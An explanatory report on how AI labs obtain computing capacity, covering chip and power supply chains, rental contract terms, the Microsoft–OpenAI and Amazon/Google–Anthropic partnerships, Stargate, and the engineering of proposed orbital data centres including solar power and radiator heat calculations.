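# Competition for Compute Among AI Labs, Including Partnerships for Data Centres in Orbit

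## How AI labs obtain computing capacity

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, compete for compute, the computing capacity used to train those models and run them for users. Compute requires specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to power them. Companies measure it in chips, operations performed or electrical power, where a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Many frontier labs, those whose models are at or near the highest current capability, rent some or all of their compute. They usually rent it from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

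In 2026 some labs also began renting from a direct rival. SpaceX, the rocket company, acquired the lab xAI early in the year, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI, lists Anthropic and Google among the outside customers now renting part of SpaceX's capacity. Anthropic announced its deal in May 2026 in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, where it said it had also "expressed interest" in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, on satellites that would carry AI chips and run them on solar power.

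### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To produce a word, a computer multiplies its input by those numbers and adds up the results, layer after layer, then repeats the process for the next word. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Nvidia's chips, known as GPUs, are the most common. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium.

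Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for its users. During training, chips run the model over enormous quantities of text, measure how far its predictions miss, adjust its numbers slightly and repeat. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Before committing to one, researchers test their ideas in smaller experiments, which also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch warns that the pattern may not be general.

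All this work draws on the same stock of chips, so a lab that runs short must limit its users, postpone research, or do both. In May, on the day it disclosed the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers. It also stopped lowering limits for Pro and Max subscribers at peak hours. Anthropic attributed these changes to the SpaceX capacity and its other recent deals.

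People disagree about how freely AI labs can move chips between research and serving users. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the view that the two compete constantly inside each company, so more compute for research leaves less for deployment. A reader replied that research teams get fixed budgets in advance and keep their chips almost fully busy, which leaves little to shift from hour to hour. The reader may well be right about daily operations, but each company still has to divide one total supply of compute when it sets those budgets.

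### The supply chain

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, lead the design of AI chips but rely on other firms to make them, mainly TSMC of Taiwan. By Epoch AI's estimate, TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. Production in existing factories is fairly quick. TSMC makes the logic die, the part that calculates, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. But C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Refitting an existing factory takes about two years. TSMC's new plants for its 3-nanometre process, which the next generation of AI chips will use, should start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona during 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

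TSMC also has reasons to be careful about how much it builds. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed each customer's forecast of its own demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively and their combined plans exceed actual demand. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

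The next step is packaging, which joins the logic die to its memory on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. TSMC does this too, under the name CoWoS, about eight weeks before shipment. According to Epoch, TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Wei said in July 2026 that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found both packaging and the most advanced manufacturing still in short supply that September. Machines for new packaging lines now take up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

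An AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers, so it needs very fast memory beside it. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The same source identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory as the main one after that. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that a new memory factory takes about two years to build and that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

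Finished chips go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks, with optical links to carry data between them. These parts also cause delays. By mid-2026, circuit boards took more than twenty weeks to arrive, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google, had named circuit boards and optical components as limits on its supply.

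A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. xAI built the first version of Colossus, near Memphis, in only 122 days, which remains an outlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the largest sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, based partly on projections. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its equipment.

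Power often takes the longest to obtain. The IEA puts the wait at two to three years for transformers, around five for gas turbines, and as long as five to ten for a grid connection in many jurisdictions. Some developers in the United States plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but they will still have to wait for turbines. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they will also need 30% to 70% more generating equipment than their demand alone would suggest, because a data centre must have reliable power and its load swings widely.

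A lab that needs much more compute this year can get it only from someone who started building years ago. Epoch's analysis of lead times found that small rentals took almost no time to arrange, while buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year, and each tenfold increase in scale added roughly another year. In an extreme example of this shortcut, Anthropic made a deal with SpaceX to get more than 300 MW of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month.

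### Ways to get capacity

A lab can own its chips and data centres, rent from a hyperscaler or a specialist provider, or lease chips from a financing vehicle, a company that investors set up to buy chips and lease them out. The choice determines who provides the upfront money and who loses it if customers don't come. Individual contracts vary, but the usual division is as follows.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who bears the loss if demand falls |
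|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The lab, with its own or borrowed money | The lab, and its lenders if it fails |
| Rental from a hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The lab, up to the sum it has committed; the hyperscaler beyond that |
| Rental from a specialist provider | The provider and its lenders | The lab until the contract ends; the provider and its lenders afterwards, or sooner if the lab cannot pay |
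| Lease from a financing vehicle | The vehicle's investors and lenders | The lab for the lease payments; the investors and lenders for whatever the chips are worth afterwards, unless another company guarantees it |

Ownership gives a lab the most control. xAI tried to work with the cloud company Oracle to train its Grok 3 model, then bought its own chips to go faster. Hyperscalers benefit from their size because they have other customers who may take chips that one lab no longer wants, and until recently they could pay for the chips out of their earnings. The IEA expects capital spending to absorb almost all of their operating cash flow in 2026.

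Specialist providers such as CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, are more exposed. CoreWeave's customers commit to a fixed amount of capacity for about five years on average. The company borrows against those contracts to buy the chips, then repays its lenders from the fees, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In November 2025 it had $14 billion of debt and another $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases that had not yet begun (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave would still owe that money if a large customer stopped paying, a risk it warns investors about in its annual report. Nvidia, its main supplier, has taken on part of the risk. Under a $6.3 billion agreement described in Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, Nvidia must pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others.

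When a lab leases chips from a financing vehicle, the vehicle takes out the loan to buy them and the lab pays rent. SpaceX's rentals are most like those of a specialist provider, except that SpaceX also trains competing models.

### Contract terms

Under a capacity agreement, a lab pays to use another company's chips. Large agreements require fixed payments, often called "take-or-pay", which the lab owes whether or not it uses the chips. The alternative, on-demand rental, charges only for what the lab uses and suits smaller jobs. The provider also has obligations. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave counted $66.8 billion of future revenue under its contracts, all of it conditional on delivering the capacity and keeping it available.

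Large installations come into service in stages, so a contract may include a ramp period, during which the lab receives part of the capacity and pays a reduced fee. A total given as "up to" a figure is a maximum. For example, Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW of new capacity due by the end of 2026. OpenAI's 2025 contract with CoreWeave is for up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to the annual report as reproduced in *Primary documents*, an unsigned wiki.

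Two further terms govern how a contract ends. During a non-cancellable period, neither side may leave without breaching the contract, except on narrow grounds in some cases. The notice period is the time between a party announcing that it will leave and the contract ending. Together, these terms can make the binding commitment much smaller than the advertised value. For example, a lab might rent 50,000 chips for 36 months at $100 million a month, with half the fee during a three-month ramp. The advertised value would be $3.45 billion. If only the first 12 months are non-cancellable and either party may then give 90 days' notice, the lab is firmly bound to pay $1.05 billion for the first year and about $300 million for the notice period, or $1.35 billion in all. The provider may also leave on 90 days' notice, so from the second year onwards the lab can count on its chips for only three months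 at a time.

### Reading the figures

Companies rarely publish the numbers that would make their deals easy to compare, but two divisions recover a good part of them:

- kilowatts per chip = power in kilowatts ÷ number of chips
- price per chip-hour = monthly fee ÷ number of chips ÷ 730

If the 50,000 chips in the invented contract sit in a 100 MW data centre, each accounts for 100,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2 kilowatts. That is more than the chip itself draws, because the total normally includes cooling, networking and the rest of the server. An average month has 730 hours, so at $100 million a month the price is $100 million ÷ 50,000 ÷ 730, or about $2.74 per chip-hour. The lab also pays for idle hours, so if the chips work only half the time, each useful hour costs $5.48. A newer chip does far more in an hour than an old one, so it may be better value even at a higher hourly price.

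Figures in gigawatts need more careful reading than figures in dollars, because companies use the unit for announced, contracted and running capacity. Announced capacity is only planned. According to the IEA, most of the gigawatt-scale projects that companies unveiled in 2025 were at a very early stage, and grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. Contracted capacity is covered by a signed agreement, though construction may not have started. Only running capacity can be used to train models or answer users. CoreWeave had about 3.1 GW under contract at the end of 2025 and a little over 0.85 GW active. Even a completed site may run below its nominal capacity for some time, since operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and install servers gradually.

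## 2019 to 2025: from one cloud partner to many suppliers

### The early partnerships

For more than five years OpenAI got almost all of its compute from or through Microsoft. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). The two companies agreed to develop computing systems together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI alone, which Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world. When the companies renewed their agreement in January 2023, Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research, products and API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

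Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to press reports cited in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. FTC staff had also obtained internal documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the three cloud companies that invested in them. In return for its investment, Microsoft got a share of OpenAI's future profits, up to a reported cap of $92 billion, and the right to use OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot. OpenAI also promised to spend billions of dollars on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

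Anthropic never tied itself to one supplier in this way. In February 2023 it said it would use Google's cloud, and Google bought shares in it. That September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* called Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the company's "primary" provider. It said Anthropic would use Amazon's chips alongside its existing arrangements and help develop later generations of Amazon's Trainium chip. Futuriom's *Amazon Will Invest Up to $4 Billion in Anthropic* (2023) noted that nothing in the announcement made the deal exclusive.

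The terms of Google's partnership with Anthropic became public through a merger inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to the CMA's decision, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held non-voting shares and notes that could convert into more of them. It also had a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. Google's contracts to supply compute and to resell Anthropic's models were both non-exclusive. The CMA concluded that Google had not gained "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.

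### What exclusivity meant

An exclusive partnership can restrict where a lab buys compute, where it sells its models, or both. OpenAI accepted both restrictions. Labs with looser contracts still had obligations when selling their models. The FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the lab could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud. Several partnerships limited how far a lab could pass on the benefits to other cloud companies.

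The suppliers also learned a lot about their customers. One cloud company internally described its partner as a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs, and at least one saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models could compete. A lab that wanted to leave would have had to give up discounts, meet its spending commitments and adapt its software to different chips.

OpenAI's more immediate problem was getting enough compute. It could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build, and by October 2024 the technology news site The Information was reporting that OpenAI's leaders found Microsoft too slow. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new business first but could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more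 capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

That arrangement ended after nine months, in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). After the restructuring that accompanied the deal, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth around $135 billion. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) gave a plausible reason for Microsoft to agree. OpenAI had by then lined up $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would have wanted on its own balance sheet.

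The restrictions on selling lasted longer. Under the April 2026 terms (OpenAI, 2026), the lab may offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear on Azure first.

The looser terms also affected the CMA's decision in March 2025 that Microsoft had not moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. In the passage quoted in Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*, the CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute, though it still found "a high level of material influence".

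### The scaling law

The labs wanted so much compute because they believed it would improve their models by a predictable amount. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and compared the results. They found that a simple curve described the improvement:

L ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the compute used in training, counted in operations, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the experiments. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The returns were small but steady, and some of the trends in the study held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

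The curve applies when a lab divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's lab DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been dividing it badly. Their model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) was trained on more text and beat an earlier one four times its size that had used the same compute. This changed how labs should divide their compute, but loss still fell predictably as compute grew. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

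This kind of forecast was very valuable to a company deciding whether to pay for a data centre years in advance. But the company could not tell from a lower loss which new abilities a model would have or what customers would pay for them. The belief that more compute would bring better results still spread well beyond the researchers. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

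### Colossus 1

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started years behind OpenAI and had no hyperscaler as a patron. In 2024 it took over an empty Electrolux appliance factory in south-west Memphis and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. By the company's account this took 122 days, and doubling the number took another 92. The existing building saved months of construction. Nobody had left a suitable power supply behind, however, and the local utility could at first deliver only about 8 MW.

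xAI brought its own generators. It parked gas turbines on trailers beside the building and used Tesla batteries to smooth the sudden swings in demand that occur when thousands of chips start or stop together. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that supplies the region's power, approved 150 MW from the grid only in November 2024. By then the first chips had been running for months.

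The turbines angered people nearby. The site is close to Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood already near heavy industry, and gas turbines emit formaldehyde and smog-forming nitrogen oxides. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. It said they had a combined capacity of about 420 MW and that none had an air permit. Local officials had treated them as temporary equipment, exempt from permits for up to 364 days. The group rejected that reading of the law, and in June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of about 247 MW.

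So the 122 days are a poor guide to how fast other companies can build. xAI saved time by using a ready-made shell and purchasing quickly, which others can copy, but also by running turbines for about a year before it had a permit. Colossus 1 later grew to the 220,000 chips that Anthropic began renting in May 2026.

### Stargate

OpenAI responded to its dependence on Microsoft with Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published on the same day in January that Microsoft loosened its terms, described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The main partners were Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI later gave the target as 10 GW.

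Oracle became the largest builder. In July 2025, Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW in addition to the first site in Abilene, Texas, bringing the total under development to more than 5 GW. The newsletter 42neurons, in *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations*, valued the partnership at over $300 billion across five years and OpenAI's 2025 contracts with CoreWeave at $22.4 billion, about twice the value of the first contract.

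Abilene shows how long it takes to get from such numbers to working chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks each building at the site using satellite images, permits and company statements. One building, with 103 MW, was running by late September 2025 and a second by December. Two more followed around May 2026. On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight, with 618 MW, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by the start of November, for a total of 824 MW. These figures count only the power for the computing equipment. With cooling and other loads, the site needs about 1.2 GW.

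Outside estimates of this kind can be wrong. The buildings at Abilene looked finished from above, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 GW. Less than a week later, Epoch AI halved the figure to 0.3 GW after Oracle said that 200 MW of computing power was running.

*U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (The Financial News, February 2026) relayed a report by The Information that disagreements among the partners had stalled the project for more than a year. Two buildings at Abilene were already working, so the trouble seems to have been more in the joint venture than in the construction. However, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, preferring to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site.

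In April 2026 Epoch AI found activity at all seven American sites, with more than 9 GW planned, but only Abilene was operating. Most of the others have completion dates at the end of 2028, and their progress since has been uneven:

- **Shackelford County, Texas.** Construction is well advanced. In November 2026 the site's power supplier received a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW, as Thomas (2026), in the Cleanview newsletter, reported. Its earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs. The new one exceeds the expected demand of 2 GW by almost 30%, in line with the IEA's estimate of the spare equipment that such sites require.
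- **Doña Ana County, New Mexico.** Oracle is to own the chips here. In September 2026 it sent the developer of a New Mexico data centre a notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond a company's control have disrupted a contract, because of energy delays, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*.
- **Milam County, Texas.** SoftBank is to own the chips. No computing power was online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.
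- **Lordstown, Ohio.** This is mainly a factory for servers and will probably have no more than 0.3 GW of computing capacity. The town has banned further data centres.

By November 2026, with nearly half of the four years gone, Stargate had about an eighth of its 10 GW in service. It could still meet its target, since the schedule always left most of the capacity until the end, but there is little room for delay. OpenAI has meanwhile kept adding to its plans, including a campus that would by itself match the original 10 GW goal. It leased the campus in August 2026 from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

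### The other contracts of 2025

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic announced a new supplier every few weeks.

| Buyer and supplier | Terms announced in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia (September) | A letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in stages | The companies dropped the staged plan; Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in February 2026 |
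| OpenAI and AMD (October) | 6 GW of chips, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026; OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares by meeting targets | The first gigawatt falls due around the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom (October) | 10 GW of chips that OpenAI designs, from late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Broadcom was short of manufacturing capacity in December 2026 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft (October) | $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft stayed the primary cloud partner but lost its remaining exclusivity in April 2026 |
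| OpenAI and Amazon (November) | $38 billion over seven years, with all the initial capacity due by the end of 2026 | The companies enlarged the contract in February 2026 |
| Anthropic and Google (October) | Up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with over 1 GW due in 2026 | A larger agreement with Google and Broadcom followed in 2026 |
| Anthropic and Fluidstack (November) | $50 billion for data centres in Texas and New York, opening from 2026 | Anthropic still listed the project in May 2026 |
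| Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia (November) | $30 billion of Azure capacity; Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion | Anthropic still listed the agreement in May 2026 |

Adding up the announced gigawatts would give a misleading total. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom promised chips, while Oracle promised complete data centres, which also need chips, so an Nvidia chip in an Oracle building can appear in both announcements. The agreements also differ in how binding they are. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia was only a letter of intent, and within five months the two companies had replaced its central term.

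Amazon has delivered more than most suppliers. Its site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Trainium chips for Anthropic, supplies 1,037 MW to its computing equipment. It is the second-largest AI data centre by power in Epoch AI's directory, ahead of Abilene, but it has less computing capacity, equivalent to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips against Abilene's just over a million. Amazon has since become a major backer of both Anthropic and OpenAI. When it enlarged its contract with OpenAI in February 2026, it also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the lab, according to the news site index.vn.

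### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have put money into labs that then bought their products. The FTC staff called this "circular spending". Critics say it inflates demand. A supplier can report growing sales even though part of the money was its own, and outside investors may take those sales as proof of demand. The lab also looks healthier than it is, because an investor who expects to get the money back as revenue can afford to pay a high price for the lab's shares.

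In Amazon's first deal with Anthropic, Amazon invested $4 billion and Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on AWS. If Anthropic spends exactly that, and each dollar of cloud service costs Amazon 60 cents to provide, Amazon would pay $4 billion for shares, receive $4 billion in fees and spend $2.4 billion on chips, buildings and electricity. It would in effect pay $2.4 billion for a stake that its accounts first record at $4 billion. It would also report $4 billion of sales and $1.6 billion of profit before other costs.

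Whether this sale represents real demand depends on what Anthropic does with the computing time. If it trains a model that people pay for, it can fund later purchases with customers' money rather than Amazon's investment. If Anthropic fails, Amazon's sales to it end as soon as the investment runs out. The amounts were small for Amazon. AWS had revenue of about $91 billion in 2023, so even if Anthropic had spent the entire commitment in one year, it would have added less than 5%.

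One cloud company replied publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate matters, handled by separate teams. The documents that FTC staff obtained make this hard to accept, because several companies appeared to link the two, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers and that its investments were small compared with its revenue.

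A better defence is that the hardware can be reused. According to the same documents, one cloud company reasoned that it ran little risk because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner could not raise more money. This is true during a shortage but much less reassuring in a slump, because whatever leaves one large lab unable to pay is likely to reduce other customers' demand for chips as well. The supplier would then be looking for new tenants as prices fell.

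By 2025 the sums were much larger and each loop included more companies. Under Anthropic's November agreement, Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for Azure, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Nvidia originally planned to invest even more in OpenAI, at $10 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI installed. The IEA estimates that a gigawatt costs $40 billion to $50 billion, so Nvidia would have covered 20% to 25% of the cost. OpenAI would have needed the rest from its own revenue, other investors or lenders, so circular money alone could not have paid for the planned 10 GW.

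## Late 2025 to mid-2026: designs for data centres in orbit

By the end of 2025 the labs had signed contracts for tens of gigawatts of capacity, but these could not shorten the wait for electricity. Several companies therefore proposed orbital data centres, which are satellites or groups of linked satellites that run AI chips on solar power.

A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunshine and needs no land, cooling water or grid connection. Philip Johnston is chief executive of Starcloud, an American startup that builds such satellites. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), he said the industry was quickly "running up on constraints" on where it could build new energy projects. SpaceX's *Starmind*, the web page for its planned constellation of that name, calls orbit "the fastest way to scale" for the same reason.

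Moving data centres to orbit does not ease the chip shortage, however. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) argues that by June 2026 chip production had replaced power as the main limit on AI computing. Its authors work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the cost model they cite, but statements from TSMC and Broadcom also point to a chip shortage. A satellite needs the same processors and memory as a data centre on Earth, so until chip production exceeds what the power supply on the ground can support, each chip sent to orbit leaves one fewer for use on Earth.

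Google has published the most detailed public design. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, November 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, a research programme to fly Google's TPUs on clusters of small satellites. SpaceX published the main figures for its first satellite design, AI1, in June 2026. With the paper and these figures, readers can check most of the engineering.

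### Sunlight

Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. In most low orbits, the average is much lower. The International Space Station and most satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, circle the Earth about 15 times a day and are in sunlight only about 60% of the time. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this cuts the average to about 800 watts. A data centre in such an orbit must also carry batteries large enough to run its chips in the dark.

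A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this loss. The satellite passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night. Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right height and angle, the plane turns once a year, so the panels keep facing the Sun. The satellite then spends at most 35 minutes a day in darkness.

Google's team says a panel in such an orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at mid-latitude. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates three to five times as much as a panel at a good site on Earth. The lower figure is more useful to a company that can choose where to build.

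SpaceX assumes that each square metre of solar panel will produce 250 watts of electricity, about 18% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches it. The AI1 satellite's peak computing load is 150 kilowatts, so it needs about 600 square metres of panel, more than the area of two tennis courts. Unfolded, the satellite would measure 70 metres from tip to tip, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8.

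Not all of SpaceX's satellites would be in constant sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the American satellite regulator, gives an example layout for 998,240 satellites. About half of them, 499,500, would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator. At the altitudes in the filing, those satellites would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, so they would need large batteries or have to stop working for part of each orbit.

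### Heat

A data centre in orbit can shed heat only by radiation, as infrared light from a panel called a radiator. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from the chips. Orbit has neither, and the vacuum insulates like the one in the wall of a flask that keeps coffee hot. Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compared the servers to "little volcanoes" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The common argument that space is cold and so cools computers for free is misleading. Elon Musk came close to it in June 2026, when he said in *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026) that "cooling is actually much easier in space than it is on Earth".

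SpaceX has a better argument about running costs. A radiator needs pumps but no chillers, fans or cooling towers, and SpaceX says this cuts the power used for cooling by a factor of ten. But the company first has to pay to build and launch the radiator.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the size of the radiator:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the radiating area in square metres, and T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a slightly hotter panel can be much smaller and radiate the same heat.

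AI1 has a radiator of 110 square metres and must get rid of 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. If both faces of the panel radiate, A is 220 square metres, and at peak

T = (150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220))^¼ ≈ 340 K, or 67 °C.

The answer depends heavily on whether the 110 square metres describe the panel or its total radiating surface.

| Heat to remove | 110 m² of panel, both faces radiating | 110 m² of radiating surface in all |
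|---|---|---|
| 150 kW (peak) | 340 K (67 °C) | 404 K (131 °C) |
| 120 kW (average) | 322 K (48 °C) | 382 K (109 °C) |

SpaceX's figure of 110 square metres is almost certainly the area of the panel, not the combined area of its two sides. In the June video, SpaceX engineers gave a figure of 1,400 watts per square metre for "double-sided" radiators, which over 110 square metres comes to 154 kilowatts, just above the peak load. That calculation fits either reading, but if 110 square metres were the combined area, the panel would have to run at 131 °C. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so the chips would have to be hotter still, and they normally have to stay below about 100 °C. SpaceX could get round this with a heat pump, but that would use more power.

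The calculation leaves out heat that the radiator absorbs. AI1 would hold its panel edge-on to the Sun, but the panel would still absorb infrared light and reflected sunlight from Earth. An extra 15 kilowatts would raise the peak temperature by about 8 degrees, to 75 °C. The chips must be warmer than that for heat to reach the panel, so the margin is fairly small at full load, though comfortable at the average load.

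No one has yet flown a radiator like this. The space station's radiators remove about 70 kilowatts of heat. Nishball and colleagues give their area as 325 square metres, while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* cites the same firm for a figure of 422. That works out to 170 to 215 watts per square metre, compared with nearly 1,400 for AI1. Part of the difference is due to temperature. The station's radiators run much colder, and a surface at 67 °C gives off 2.4 times as much heat as one at freezing point.

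The radiator's weight is the harder problem. According to Forethought, radiators of the station's era shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's radiator would weigh 11.5 tonnes, while SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton implies that the entire satellite weighs only about two tonnes. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels with special coatings could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the radiator's weight to between 0.4 and 0.9 tonnes. Prototypes have shown that the materials work, but nobody has deployed them at this scale.

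Musk has answered doubts about shedding heat in orbit by pointing to more than 10,000 working Starlink satellites. Operating them is relevant experience, but Google's team estimates that one recent model has only 28 kilowatts of solar power, less than a fifth of AI1's peak load.

### Radiation

The atmosphere and Earth's magnetic field protect chips on the ground from most space radiation. In orbit, fast protons and cosmic rays pass through chips. Over the years, this radiation causes electric charge to build up in a chip's insulating layers, which wears the chip out. A single particle can also flip a bit, for example from 0 to 1, without damaging the chip.

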